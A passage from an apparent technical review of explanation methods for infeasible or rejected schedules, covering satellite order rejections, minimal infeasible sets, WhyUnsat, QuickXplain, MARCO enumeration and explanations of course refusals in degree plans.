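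The layer examines one time step at a time, so it cannot show that an action now would use up memory needed for a better picture an hour later. One practical reason for this is that the schedule has 9,000 steps, and each one already takes more than 3,500 calculations. A scheduler that learned by trial and error also has no constraint model, so someone would have to write one before extracting a minimal infeasible set.

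### Answers from a database and from tables

An earlier system, described by Powell and Riccardi (2023) in *Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs for Explainable Satellite Scheduling*, did use a constraint model to produce the schedule. It stored the solver's schedule in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them, so that ground staff could ask about a complicated schedule in their own words. For each moment, the graph records the action, the memory in use, and whether the satellite has daylight, land below it and a ground station within reach. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, turns the operator's question into a database query, and needed four to eight attempts to write one that would run. It then writes an answer from the records and a prompt that states the scheduling rules in words.

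The paper reports three test questions. One was whether the satellite could send data at second 51. The system correctly answered that no ground station was within reach, but then guessed from the station's ID number alone that the station might be incompatible. In another, an operator asked which actions were possible between seconds 41 and 56. Powell and Riccardi point out that the answer did not mention taking pictures.

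The remaining answer, on why the satellite was processing pictures, has more serious faults. It lists daylight as a necessary condition, but the rules in the prompt require daylight for taking pictures, not for processing them. It also treats a 1,000-byte rise in used memory as a rise in free memory. Powell and Riccardi still describe this explanation as correct. The daylight claim is a clear case of non-causal attribution. Lack of access to the rules cannot have caused it, since the prompt contained them, but the system had no step that compared the answer with them. A journal version of the work, *Question answering over knowledge graphs for explainable satellite scheduling* (2025), evaluates answers for correctness, validity and linguistic quality.

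In a later experiment, described in *Generating textual explanations for scheduling systems*, Powell and Riccardi (2025) gave language models only some rules and tables of start times and processing times. The ten schedules were for standard job-shop problems, in which jobs share a set of machines, rather than for satellites. The researchers asked whether a change was possible, such as making a job ten minutes longer or swapping two jobs, and used a separate program to check each yes-or-no answer. GPT-4 got 59% right and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 got 35%, while random guessing would get about half.

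Both models are now old, so how the experiment scored their explanations matters more than the percentages. The correctness check covered only the yes-or-no answer, not the reason that followed it. "Completeness" meant mentioning the jobs and machines in the question and using similar wording, and LLaMA-3.1 scored 0.96 on it while getting most of its answers wrong. Khan uses the same word for a set of constraints that is enough to rule out an order. The prompt also told the models that jobs and machines could be in any sequence, although a job-shop problem normally fixes the sequence of machines for each job, so an answer could be right under the prompt's rules but wrong under the solver's.

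### Argumentation that can certify a schedule

None of this means that argumentation itself is unreliable. Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*, use it to prove that a schedule meets certain conditions or to show where it fails. They divide jobs among identical machines (nurses, in their running example) so that the last job finishes as early as possible.

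Each argument has the form "nurse i does job j", and two arguments attack each other if they give the same job to different nurses. A set of arguments is stable if no member attacks another and every argument outside the set has an attacker inside it. The paper proves that a schedule is feasible exactly when its arguments form a stable set. A schedule fails this test if two nurses have the same job, because their arguments attack each other, or if a job has no nurse, because nothing in the set attacks the arguments that assign it. In both cases, the explanation identifies the job.

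The method also tests whether the nurse who finishes last could finish earlier by handing over one job or swapping it for a shorter one. In one example, a nurse has jobs of one and two hours while a colleague has a single one-hour job. Giving the first nurse's one-hour job to the colleague cuts the longest shift from three hours to two, which is easy to check. Čyras and colleagues prove that such an explanation exists exactly when the schedule fails one of their tests. The time to find it grows at most with the square of the number of jobs times the square of the number of nurses.

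Passing these tests does not make a schedule optimal, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose one nurse has two five-hour jobs and another has four two-hour jobs, so the last job ends after ten hours. Moving any single job would make the finish later, and so would swapping a five-hour job for a two-hour one. But exchanging one five-hour job for two two-hour jobs would give both nurses nine hours. The ten-hour schedule would still pass because the tests don't include that exchange.

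This form of argumentation works on a finished schedule because inspecting that schedule is enough to show whether it breaks a rule or would gain from a swap. But a customer with a rejected order is asking about every schedule the satellites could have flown, and inspecting one of them cannot answer that.

*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to field crews, adding travel, skills and equipment. In the study, 28 employees of the Italian software company Terranova solved planning problems faster and more accurately with the tool than by hand.

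### Khan's baseline

For each rejected order, Khan's layer finds the passes on which a satellite could take the picture. It checks each pass separately against the finished schedule for time clashes, a missing downlink or insufficient memory. It then picks the pass with the fewest obstacles and reports those obstacles as the reason for the rejection. The obstacles have the same category names as the certificates, so the two are easy to compare.

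Khan compared them on the seven infeasible orders and treated the certificate as the correct answer. The baseline gave nine reasons in all.

| Infeasible orders | Certificate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | missing downlink and full memory | missing downlink |
| 2 | full memory | full memory and missing downlink |
| 2 | one reason | the same reason |

Khan counts the extra downlink in the middle row as a non-causal attribution, which gives an error rate of 2 in 7, or 29%. The top row contains all three orders whose certificates include two kinds of obstacle, and the baseline missed one of the two kinds for each order.

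### One order, two kinds of satellite

The three orders in the top row could use a pass on S3 or a pass on S1 or S2, which have no downlink. A picture needs 1.8 GB, but S3 has only 1.6 GB free, and its pass for these orders must come before it can send any data down. The certificate therefore lists insufficient memory on S3 and the missing downlink on the others. The baseline chose a pass on S1 or S2, so its explanation included only the missing downlink and left out memory.

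Khan considers this the more serious failure and warns that incomplete reasons lead to corrections that have no effect. Yet Khan also writes that removing either obstacle would get these orders accepted. If that is right, an operator who heard only about the missing downlink could arrange one for S1, and the order would go through. Not knowing the alternative would still be a disadvantage, because finding another 0.2 GB on S3 might be much easier than finding a ground station for S1.

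The baseline's answer is a rough correction set. It lists the obstacles someone would have to change to make one pass usable, and choosing the pass with the fewest obstacles gives the shortest list. A minimal infeasible set has to include an obstacle from every pass, because one usable pass would be enough to schedule the order. Khan's test therefore marks the baseline down for not answering a question it isn't designed to address. The baseline's answer is incomplete for an operator who wants to know why the order is impossible, but it might be enough for one who wants to know the least they could change.

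Khan's own figures raise a problem for this reading. S1 starts with as little free memory as S3, so the picture should be too large for it as well, and S1 can never send anything down to make room. Adding a downlink after the picture would then not be enough. But Khan says the missing downlink is the only obstacle on the chosen pass, which implies that there was room. The paper does not give the memory available on each pass, so it is hard to tell which is right. If S1 lacked room, the baseline missed an obstacle on the pass it examined and its advice would fail, but Khan would also be wrong that either repair is enough.

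### Two orders with one reason too many

For the two orders in the middle row, the certificate lists only memory. According to Khan, the baseline also listed a missing downlink because "the candidate satellites lack downlink access". If so, the baseline may not have been wrong. In Khan's model, a satellite cannot use a pass unless it has a downlink afterwards, however much memory is free. If none of an order's passes had a later downlink, that alone would make the order infeasible. The order would then have at least two minimal infeasible sets, one about memory and one about downlinks. Listing both obstacles would be correct, and more useful than listing one, because both would need repair.

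In Khan's counterfactual tests, however, adding only memory made these two orders schedulable, so each must have had at least one pass with a later downlink. The missing downlinks did not rule out the orders by themselves, and Khan is right that extra memory was enough.

This makes the baseline's choice of pass puzzling. A pass with a later downlink and too little memory has only one obstacle, so the baseline should have preferred it to a pass with two. Perhaps that pass also clashed in time with the one scheduled order, so that both passes had two obstacles. The clash would exist in the finished schedule, but it could not make the new order infeasible, because the solver was free to drop the scheduled one. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper does not list the passes for these orders.

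The label "non-causal" also depends on which certificate the deletion filter returned. One of these orders may resemble the earlier simplified order, where S1 has no downlink and a full memory, and the only obstacle on S3 is a full memory. Adding memory would then be enough to get the order accepted, as in Khan's test. But if the filter had tested the constraints in a different sequence, it could have returned the set that includes the missing downlink, and the baseline's answer would have matched it exactly.

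Khan warns that an operator who believed the baseline might pay for an unnecessary ground-station contact, but an extra contact would not necessarily be wasted. In the model, sending data down frees memory, and at the satellites' rate of 15 megabits per second, sending 0.2 GB takes less than two minutes. A contact before the picture is taken could therefore solve the memory problem on a satellite that already has a downlink afterwards. Khan's statement that memory would still block the orders if a downlink were available holds for a downlink after the picture.

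### What the comparison can support

The three-out-of-three result was inevitable, because a method that reports on one pass cannot identify an obstacle that exists only on another. The 29% represents two errors in seven hand-made cases. Neither figure shows how often such errors would occur in a working fleet.

Because the comparison treats the certificates as the correct answers, it cannot find fault with them. If an order has several minimal infeasible sets, its certificate contains only one. When a rebuilt explanation gives a true reason from another set, the comparison can count that reason as an error, and it never penalises the certificate for omitting it. A fairer test would compare both explanations with the full list of minimal infeasible sets, which is practical for ten orders, or make the repairs each explanation suggests and check whether the order is then scheduled.

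Khan presents the baseline as the pattern shared by all existing explanation systems for satellite scheduling, but it differs from each of Powell and Riccardi's systems. The argumentation layer compares actions at one moment, the knowledge graph answers questions about stored records, and the experiment with tables was about job-shop scheduling. None of them searches a rejected order's passes for the one with the fewest obstacles, as the baseline does. They have other faults, some of them worse, but Khan's percentages do not measure those.

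Khan's paper does not mention Crosscheck, a stronger rival that was available. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes this tool for planners of NASA's Perseverance rover. Crosscheck analyses why activities failed to fit given their constraints and suggests which constraints to relax.

Khan's introduction lists a further failure of post-hoc layers, which is that their explanations may change when the solver runs again with a different random seed. The experiments don't demonstrate this failure, although the paper says they demonstrate all three. Khan's eight runs tested only the certificates. Khan did not rerun the baseline, explaining that it was not designed for that. The concern is reasonable, because the baseline reads the finished schedule, and a new seed may produce a different schedule of equal value. Running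 the baseline on the same eight schedules would have shown whether its explanations changed for this instance.

Khan acknowledges several of these limits, including the single instance and the simple baseline. Khan also did not test the explanations on operators, so it is unknown whether the extra reason in the middle row would have led anyone to book a ground station.

### What a better layer could do

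The most obvious improvement is to report on every pass. For the three orders with joint causes, such a layer would list both the missing downlink on S1 or S2 and the full memory on S3. Khan accepts that this could reduce non-causal attributions, but argues that inspecting passes cannot prove that two obstacles are jointly necessary, because doing so requires reasoning over the solver's constraints.

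That is true of scheduling in general, but too pessimistic about Khan's instance. Every order in the model is optional, and the other orders only take up time and memory, so an order that does not fit when all of them are dropped cannot fit when they are present. For each pass, the layer therefore only needs to check whether a downlink follows it and whether the picture would fit in memory if the satellite had already sent down as much as it could. If every pass fails a check, the order is infeasible, and the list of failures proves it without another call to the solver.

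The operator would learn more from such a list than from a single certificate. For the simplified order, taking one obstacle from each satellite gives a minimal infeasible set, and there are two such sets. Clearing every obstacle on one satellite gives a repair, so the operator can see that S3 needs one change and S1 needs two. The explanation would also stay the same across seeds, since it depends on orbits and starting memory, not on which schedule the solver chose.

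To do this, the layer must have the scheduler's rules and data and check what they allow in any schedule, not only the finished one. It would then be reasoning over the constraints, so it would no longer be post-hoc in the sense used here.

The shortcut stops working once some orders are compulsory. Suppose an operator has promised pictures to two customers, and a new order's only pass clashes with the first customer's picture. The first customer's picture could move to a later pass, but there it clashes with the second customer's, which might be able to move as well. Each pass looks possible when examined alone, but finding out whether all three pictures fit means trying combinations, which requires the solver. Outcompeted orders need the solver too, because the layer must solve again to find how much including one would worsen the schedule.

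## Unworkable project and event schedules: several minimal sets for one failure

In many planning problems, every task is compulsory. If the tasks cannot all fit, the solver reports that the model is infeasible and returns no plan. A post-hoc layer then has no plan to examine, so an explanation has to come from the constraints. *WhyUnsat* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell, 2026) presents a tool that finds such explanations for industrial planning, timetabling and scheduling problems.

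For the machine job and the satellite orders, every minimal infeasible set contained the request constraint. The plans in this section are infeasible even without a request. Two minimal sets for the same plan may share few or no constraints, and which one the planner sees can depend on the tool.

### A project with 200 tasks

The main example is a project with 200 tasks and six machines. Each task has a time window and a running time, in hours, that depends on the machine. A machine runs one task at a time, without interruption, and some tasks must end before others start.

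WhyUnsat relies on a SAT solver, which accepts only yes-or-no variables and clauses. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which must be true. To limit machine 3 to one task at a time, one can write the clause "the first task is not on machine 3 at this hour, or the second is not" for every pair of tasks and every hour. Two hundred tasks form 19,900 pairs, so a rule that a planner can state in one line can become more than 100,000 clauses. The whole project takes about 1.5 million clauses.

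WhyUnsat traces the failure to eight constraints. For each constraint, the last column of the table gives one way the conflict could be resolved if that constraint were removed.

| Constraint | Clauses | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| General rules of the problem | 295,414 | tasks need not run properly, or at all |
| Task 112: hours 20 to 50; takes 10 hours on machine 3 or 12 on machine 6 | 682 | task 137 can start at hour 20 |
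| Task 137: hours 20 to 50; takes 11 or 12 hours on the same machines | 713 | tasks 191 and 199 get a machine each |
| Task 191: hours 30 to 50; takes 11 or 12 hours | 483 | tasks 137 and 199 get a machine each |
| Task 199: hours 30 to 50; takes 11 or 12 hours | 483 | tasks 137 and 191 get a machine each |
| Machine 3 runs one task at a time | 132,803 | tasks can overlap on machine 3 |
| Machine 6 runs one task at a time | 160,691 | tasks can overlap on machine 6 |
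| Task 112 ends before task 137 starts | 496 | task 137 can run on machine 3 while task 112 runs on machine 6 |

The conflict is simple enough to check by hand. Task 112 cannot start before hour 20 and takes at least 10 hours, so it ends at hour 30 at the earliest. Task 137 has to wait for it, so tasks 137, 191 and 199 must all run between hours 30 and 50. Each takes at least 11 hours. Only machines 3 and 6 can run them, so two of the three must share a machine. Those two need at least 22 hours, but only 20 are available.

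Every constraint in the set is necessary, but some of the numbers in them don't affect the conflict. Of the window times for tasks 112 and 137, only the opening of 112's and the closing of 137's matter. The explanation would have shown this if the modeller had written each window as two constraints, but it would also have been longer. Letting task 191 finish two hours later, at hour 52, would be enough to resolve this conflict, because task 191 could then follow task 137 on machine 3 and leave machine 6 for task 199. The other 196 tasks might still not fit.

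### Minimal sets of clauses and minimal sets of constraints

A tool could look for a minimal set of clauses and report the constraints they came from. That list may include constraints that the conflict doesn't need. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues demonstrate this with a small example in symbols, which fits the following story. A firm has three constraints:

- Transport: the delivery needs the van or the bike, and the pickup needs the van or the car.
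- Garage: the van and the car are out of service.
- Bicycle shed: the bike is out of service.

The delivery cannot go ahead because it has neither a van nor a bike. This conflict uses one clause from each of the three constraints, and all three clauses are necessary. But the schedule would be unworkable even without the constraint about the bike, because the other two constraints already rule out the pickup. A planner who relied on the longer explanation might have the bike repaired and still have no plan.

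Nieuwenhuis and colleagues therefore judge minimality by whole constraints. The clauses of the cited constraints must together be infeasible, and removing all the clauses of any one constraint must make the rest feasible.

The modeller decides what counts as one constraint, and may want more than one definition. *Investigating Explanations of Infeasibility for Test Laboratory Scheduling Problems* (Aliu, 2025) describes a tool, already in industrial use, that lets planners choose whether an explanation lists exact constraints, resources, or tasks or projects. For the 200-task conflict, an explanation by resource would list machines 3 and 6, which would suit someone who can rent a machine. An explanation by task would list tasks 112, 137, 191 and 199, which would suit someone who can renegotiate a deadline.

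### From the solver's proof to a short list

WhyUnsat starts from the proof that a modern SAT solver can record when it finds a model infeasible. Recording the proof takes less than 2% extra time on average. A separate program, called a proof trimmer, picks out the original clauses that the proof used. These clauses form an infeasible core, usually much smaller than the full model. WhyUnsat gives the core back to the solver, which often finds a proof that uses even fewer clauses. By default, WhyUnsat repeats this until a round removes less than 20% of the clauses in the core. Repeating until nothing changes would take too long on large problems, and the result might still not be minimal.

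WhyUnsat next maps the clauses in the core back to constraints. The same clause can come from several constraints, so there may be a choice of which constraints to include. WhyUnsat first takes every constraint that is the only source of some clause in the core. It then repeatedly adds the constraint that accounts for the most remaining clauses, until all are covered. This quickly finds a small hitting set, though not always the smallest.

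The chosen constraints include the whole core, so they certainly conflict, and WhyUnsat shows them to the planner immediately. In the 200-task project, all eight appeared after 6.2 seconds, about as long as the solver took to find the project infeasible.

Proving that all eight were necessary took another 2.3 seconds. WhyUnsat does this with the deletion method described earlier, but runs many feasibility checks at once, each leaving out a different constraint. If the remaining constraints are feasible, the omitted one is necessary. Otherwise, WhyUnsat discards it, interrupts the other checks and restarts them without it.

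The restart is essential. Suppose a concert and a wedding both need a hall that is closed. One constraint contains the rules about the hall, another requires the concert to take place, and the third requires the wedding to take place. Leaving out either event still leaves a conflict, but if WhyUnsat discarded both based on the first round of checks, the remaining rules would no longer conflict.

In the same example, the explanation can depend on which check finishes first. If the check without the concert finishes first, the explanation includes the hall and the wedding, whereas if the check without the wedding does, it includes the hall and the concert. A busy processor could therefore change which organiser's event appears in the explanation from one run to the next.

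### Sixty failed plans

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues tested WhyUnsat on 20 infeasible instances each of project scheduling, timetabling and event planning. They compared it with two older tools, MUSer2 and HaifaHLMUC, and limited every run to ten minutes. The averages below count an unfinished run as the full ten minutes, except MUSer2's average of 209.1 seconds for timetabling, which leaves out five runs that produced no first explanation. Counting those runs as ten minutes each would raise the average to about 307 seconds.

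| Problem | Tool | Constraints in the last set found | Average time to first explanation | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | WhyUnsat | 4 to 36 | 22.6 s | 40.4 s |
| | MUSer2 | 4 to 38 | 125.5 s | 187.3 s |
| | HaifaHLMUC | none found | – | – |
| Timetables | WhyUnsat | 15 to 59 | 7.5 s | 9.2 s |
| | MUSer2 | 46 to 62 | 209.1 s | 307 s |
| | HaifaHLMUC | 14 to 66 | 91.6 s | 134.5 s |
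| Events | WhyUnsat | 3 to 7 | 3.5 s | 46.7 s |
| | MUSer2 | 11 to 24 | 0.7 s | 14.1 s |
| | HaifaHLMUC | 5 to 12 | 1.1 s | 600 s |

WhyUnsat was the only tool to finish on all 60 instances. It had advantages beyond its method, including 16 processor cores and a faster solver. The test problems also suited it. The older tools work best on circuit designs, which have thousands of constraints of about three clauses each. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues say WhyUnsat is unsuitable for such problems.

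Part of the difference comes from how the tools switch constraints on and off. MUSer2 adds a variable to the model for each constraint, to act as a switch. In a separate test with a single solver, adding such switches raised the average time to prove a project infeasible from 84 to 172 seconds and multiplied the time for timetables by five. WhyUnsat avoids these switches by giving the solver a new file for each check.

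WhyUnsat and MUSer2 both finished on 51 instances, and their minimal sets differed in size every time. In six cases the difference was a single constraint, possibly because only one of the tools counts the general rules as a constraint. In the other 45, the tools must have returned different minimal sets. For one project, WhyUnsat's set had 4 constraints and MUSer2's had 32.

### Event plans with a short reason and a long one

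The contrast is most consistent in event planning. WhyUnsat reduced 18 of the 20 failures to three constraints each, and the other two to six and seven. MUSer2's sets for the same plans had between 11 and 24 constraints. A minimal infeasible set cannot contain another, so the long sets are not the short ones with constraints added, and each plan fails for at least two reasons. The result surprised Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, so they checked it in several ways.

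Shorter conflicts are easier for a person to read but take the solver longer to prove. The feasibility checks became harder as WhyUnsat's sets shrank, probably because fewer constraints leave the solver more possibilities to rule out. MUSer2 finished sooner because the long conflicts have easy proofs. HaifaHLMUC also moved towards short conflicts but ran out of time on all 20 plans. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suspect that WhyUnsat reaches the short conflicts because of how it covers the core with few constraints, but they have not tested this.

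WhyUnsat's first explanations for the event plans had 15 to 26 constraints, most of them unnecessary, so a planner who stopped it early would have missed the benefit of a minimal set. For the other two problem types, the first explanation was already minimal in 21 of 40 cases, and many of the rest had only a few unnecessary constraints.

Two tools can return different minimal infeasible sets for the same failed event plan, and both explanations are sound. Planners who compared the results could easily conclude that one tool was faulty, but each set is a certificate that they can check. Disagreement between two post-hoc explanations would be harder to resolve, because neither comes with a proof.

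Resolving the three-constraint conflict may not repair the plan, just as the ninth hour did not get the machine job accepted. Aliu warns of the same problem in test laboratories.

Khan's perfect stability score came from a single routine, so it does not measure differences between tools. A firm that replaced MUSer2 with WhyUnsat could get a different explanation for the same failure, even if the model had not changed. Upgrading WhyUnsat with a new solver or proof trimmer, which it allows, could have the same effect, because a different proof can lead to a different minimal set.

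### Ranking the constraints

One remedy is to decide in advance which constraints an explanation should favour. Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, argues that users want explanations containing the most important constraints, and gives an algorithm that follows a ranking of the constraints. The algorithm works with any solver that can check feasibility.

*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) works through an example in which eight constraints, ranked from 1 (most preferred) to 8, have two minimal infeasible sets, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}. After confirming that the eight constraints conflict, QuickXplain splits the list in half and tests the preferred half. If that half is already infeasible, the algorithm can ignore the other. If it is feasible, any conflict must include a constraint from the less preferred half, so the algorithm searches there first while enforcing the whole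 preferred half. It then keeps the constraints it found and searches the preferred half in the same way.

| Check | Constraints tested | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | feasible | something from 5 to 8 is necessary |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | feasible | 7 or 8 is necessary |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | infeasible | keep 7, drop 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | infeasible | drop 5 and 6 |
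| 5 | 7 | feasible | something from 1 to 4 is necessary |
| 6 | 1, 2, 7 | feasible | 3 or 4 is necessary |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | feasible | keep 4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | feasible | keep 3 |
| 9 | 3, 4, 7 | infeasible | drop 1 and 2 |

The answer is {3, 4, 7}. It is minimal because each constraint that the algorithm kept is still necessary at the end. For example, the algorithm kept constraint 7 because constraints 1 to 6 were feasible without it, so 3 and 4 are feasible without it too. Junker's paper did not prove that the algorithm always works, but Rodler supplied a proof.

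A deletion filter would need only eight checks here, but QuickXplain is much faster when a small conflict lies in a long list, because one check can discard a large block of constraints. Halving a list of 1,000 constraints ten times leaves one, so QuickXplain can find three conflicting constraints in the list with fewer than 60 checks, while a plain deletion filter needs 1,000.

QuickXplain returns the same set as a deletion filter that starts with the least preferred constraint and works backwards. The filter drops constraint 8 if the others still conflict without it, then does the same for 7, and so on up the list. The ranking and the model together determine a single answer, so two tools that follow this rule must return the same set, provided that every check runs to completion. Checks can run in parallel without changing the answer, as long as the algorithm uses their results in the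 fixed sequence. Vidal, Felfernig and colleagues, in *Explanations for over-constrained problems using QuickXPlain with speculative executions*, describe a version of QuickXplain that starts checks before it is clear whether they will be needed.

Combining a ranking with WhyUnsat's proof trimming would lose part of this guarantee. Trimming is quick because it discards most of the model before any deletion begins, but it doesn't use the ranking, so it may discard a constraint that belongs to the preferred explanation. A later search of the remaining constraints could not then find that explanation.

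Ranking the constraints doesn't favour short explanations. QuickXplain prioritises avoiding the last-ranked constraint above everything else, so it would return a conflict of 50 constraints rather than a conflict of two if only the shorter one contained that constraint.

### Putting a cost on each constraint

Planners who care about both length and content can give each constraint a weight and ask for the infeasible set with the lowest total weight. Gamba and colleagues developed a method for this while working on step-by-step explanations of logic puzzles. It uses the fact that every infeasible set shares at least one constraint with every correction set.

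In the machine job example, the constraints are the request r, the opening hours c1, the earlier bookings c2 and the absent operator c3. Suppose the shop would rather not discuss its staff with customers, so it gives c3 a penalty of 5 and each of the others a penalty of 1.

1. The method starts with the cheapest set of all, the empty one, which is feasible. It adds constraints for as long as the set stays feasible and reaches {c1, c2, c3}. Only r is left out, so {r} is a correction set, and every infeasible set must contain r.
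2. The cheapest set containing r is {r}, which is feasible and grows to {r, c1}. This leaves out c2 and c3, so every infeasible set must contain at least one of them.
3. The cheapest set that meets both conditions is {r, c2}. It is feasible, and adding either c1 or c3 would make it infeasible. Every infeasible set must therefore also contain c1 or c3.
4. The cheapest set that meets all three conditions is {r, c1, c2}, with a cost of 3. It is infeasible, so the method stops.

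This set has the lowest total weight of any set that meets the three conditions. Every infeasible set must meet them, so none can have a lower weight. The shorter explanation, {r, c3}, has a total weight of 6. It would have the lowest weight if all four constraints were weighted equally.

Finding the lowest-cost set is at least as hard as finding the smallest, because the two problems are the same when all costs are equal. Gamba and colleagues place the problem in a complexity class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. In their early experiments, the method spent about 90% of its time looking for low-cost sets that met the conditions so far, rather than checking whether those sets were feasible.

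Two sets can also tie for the lowest total weight, in which case the method may return either. Doubling the weight at each step down a ranking removes all ties and gives the same answer as QuickXplain. In Rodler's example, the weights would run from 1 for the first constraint to 128 for the eighth, so {3, 4, 7} would total 76 and {4, 5, 8} would total 152. With 200 constraints, the weights would be far too large for ordinary solvers, so QuickXplain is the simpler choice.

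Whoever sets the ranking or the costs also decides which reasons stay hidden. With the costs above, the machine shop would tell every such customer about the opening hours and never about the operator. The explanation would be sound, minimal and stable, but a customer who paid for a ninth hour would still be refused because of the operator. When the choice of set is arbitrary, another run or another tool might reveal the second reason.

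### Listing all the sets

A planner who wants every reason a schedule fails can ask for all the minimal infeasible sets. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm, MARCO, that reports these sets one at a time, so the planner can use those already found even if the search never finishes. *Enumerating Infeasibility* (Liffiton and Malik, 2013) had earlier set out the algorithm's main loop in twelve lines.

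MARCO keeps a map of the groups of constraints whose feasibility it already knows, and repeatedly picks a group that it has not yet covered. If the group is infeasible, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal infeasible set, and every larger group containing that set must also be infeasible. If the group is feasible, MARCO adds constraints until no more will fit, and every smaller group inside the result must also be feasible. The machine job has 16 possible groups, including the empty one, and five rounds are enough to cover them:

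| Group chosen | Result | Groups newly covered |
|---|---|---|
| {r, c1, c2, c3} | infeasible, shrinks to {r, c3} | 4 |
| {r, c1, c2} | infeasible, already minimal | 1 |
| {c1, c2, c3} | feasible | 8 |
| {r, c1} | feasible, nothing more fits | 2 |
| {r, c2} | feasible, nothing more fits | 1 |

The first two rounds give both minimal infeasible sets. The constraints missing from the three feasible groups, {r}, {c2, c3} and {c1, c3}, are the minimal correction sets, so the planner also learns the possible repairs. In *MARCO*, Liffiton offers a program that accepts grouped constraints and uses MUSer2 for the shrinking. On the event plans, it might therefore report long conflicts first, but the map would keep it from reporting the same one twice.

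Listing every minimal infeasible set is often impractical. Suppose that 20 events each need a hall for one evening, and the hall has only ten evenings free. Any ten events fit but any 11 conflict, so every group of 11 is a minimal infeasible set, and there are 167,960 such groups. With 22 events and 11 free evenings, there would be 646,646. Reading the list would also be a waste of time, since every set shows the same shortage of evenings.

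Machine learning can speed up the search, but only modestly. Ijima and Yawata trained a neural network to predict which constraints to remove, using the sets already found as a guide and without calling the solver. A correction routine then tests the result, so a wrong prediction slows the search but cannot produce a false explanation. If the network has removed too much, the routine puts constraints back in reverse order until the conflict returns, and then shrinks the set in the usual way.

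With a limit of 10,000 feasibility checks on small random problems, MARCO found 1.79 times as many sets with the network as without it, counting both minimal infeasible and maximal feasible sets. On three other collections of problems, the ratio ranged from 1.30 to 2.46. When Ijima and Yawata added the same network to two other enumeration algorithms, TOME and ReMUS, the ratios were only 1.11 and 0.75, so ReMUS found fewer sets with the network than without it. They had trained the network with MARCO, and they suggest training a separate one for each algorithm. The comparison counts checks rather than time, which is reasonable when each check is slow. Adding two or three events to the hall example would cancel out even the largest of these gains.

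Once a planner has one explanation, one more check may be more useful than a long list of conflicts. The planner temporarily removes the cited constraints, except for the general rules, and uses the solver to check whether the remaining constraints can all be satisfied together. If they can't, the plan has another conflict that includes none of the removed constraints, so repairing the first conflict cannot resolve it. If they can, other conflicts may still exist, but each includes at least one of the removed constraints.

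## A course refused in a degree plan: when the objective is part of the reason

The failed project and event plans had no solution, so the objective played no part in explaining them. A degree plan usually has many solutions, and a course may be missing because the university's rules exclude it or because another course scores better on the objective. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) introduced X-MILP, which explains both kinds of refusal with a minimal infeasible set. In 2026, Lera-Leri and colleagues followed it with LLMxMIP, which uses a language model to turn the set into a paragraph of English.

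LLMxMIP's main test case is a real bachelor's degree in information and communications technology at Western Sydney University. The degree has 82 courses, 16 of them compulsory, and seven majors, and a student must complete at least one major. It normally lasts six semesters, with four courses in each. The student names a job, and the optimiser looks for the plan that comes closest to teaching the skills the job requires. An Australian government dataset gives the required skill levels for 118 jobs.

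### From a question to a constraint

Both methods use templates to turn a question into a request constraint. In the degree model, x(u, s) equals 1 if course u is in semester s.

| Question | Request constraint |
|---|---|
| Why is u not in semester 4? | x(u, 4) = 1 |
| Why is u not before semester 4? | x(u, 1) + x(u, 2) + x(u, 3) = 1 |
| Why is u in the plan? | the six variables for u add up to 0 |
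| Why is u in the plan instead of v? | the variables for u add up to 0 and those for v add up to 1 |

The last question produces two request constraints, and a minimal infeasible set may contain only one of them. For example, a student might ask why her plan includes Cybersecurity instead of Computational Finance. If Cybersecurity is compulsory, removing it is enough to cause a conflict, so the answer may contain nothing about Computational Finance.

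Questions about groups are ambiguous. A user who asks "Why do these three activities finish on day 10?" could want at least one of them to finish on another day, or all three. The X-MILP paper uses the first reading in its table of templates and the second in its text. A proof that the three cannot all move would be the wrong answer for someone who wanted to move one. *TRACE-cs* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) describes a similar system for degree plans that guards against such mistakes by showing the student its interpretation of her question and looking for an answer only after she confirms it.

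### Three possible outcomes

X-MILP and LLMxMIP next add the "at least as good" bound described earlier, f(x) ≤ f*, where f* is the value of the best plan and lower is better. There are three possible outcomes:

- The solver finds no conflict. The student's alternative is as good as the plan she received.
- The solver returns a minimal infeasible set without the bound. The rules alone exclude the request, so it is infeasible.
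- The solver returns a minimal infeasible set that includes the bound. No plan can include the request and still match the best score.

A small example shows how the last outcome arises. Suppose a student who wants to work in security has one free slot. Cybersecurity would bring her up to the level her job requires, while Computational Finance would leave her three levels short. Let s equal 1 if Cybersecurity is in the plan, and f equal 1 if Computational Finance is. The best plan has no shortfall, so these three constraints conflict, although any two of them can hold together:

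- the request: f = 1
- the free slot: s + f ≤ 1
- the objective bound: 3(1 − s) ≤ 0

Lera-Leri and colleagues say that in this outcome the request is compatible with the rules but leads to a worse plan. That is true in the example, but the set doesn't prove it. Suppose Computational Finance also has a prerequisite that the student has no time to take. The rules now exclude the course whatever its score, but the three constraints above are still a minimal infeasible set, so the solver may return them. The student would read that the course suits her job less well, reply that she doesn't mind, and be refused again because of the prerequisite.

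A minimal infeasible set that leaves out the objective bound proves that the request is infeasible. If the set includes the bound, the request may still be infeasible, or it may be feasible only in a worse plan. To find out which, the system has to remove the bound and run one more feasibility check.

### What the bound tells the student

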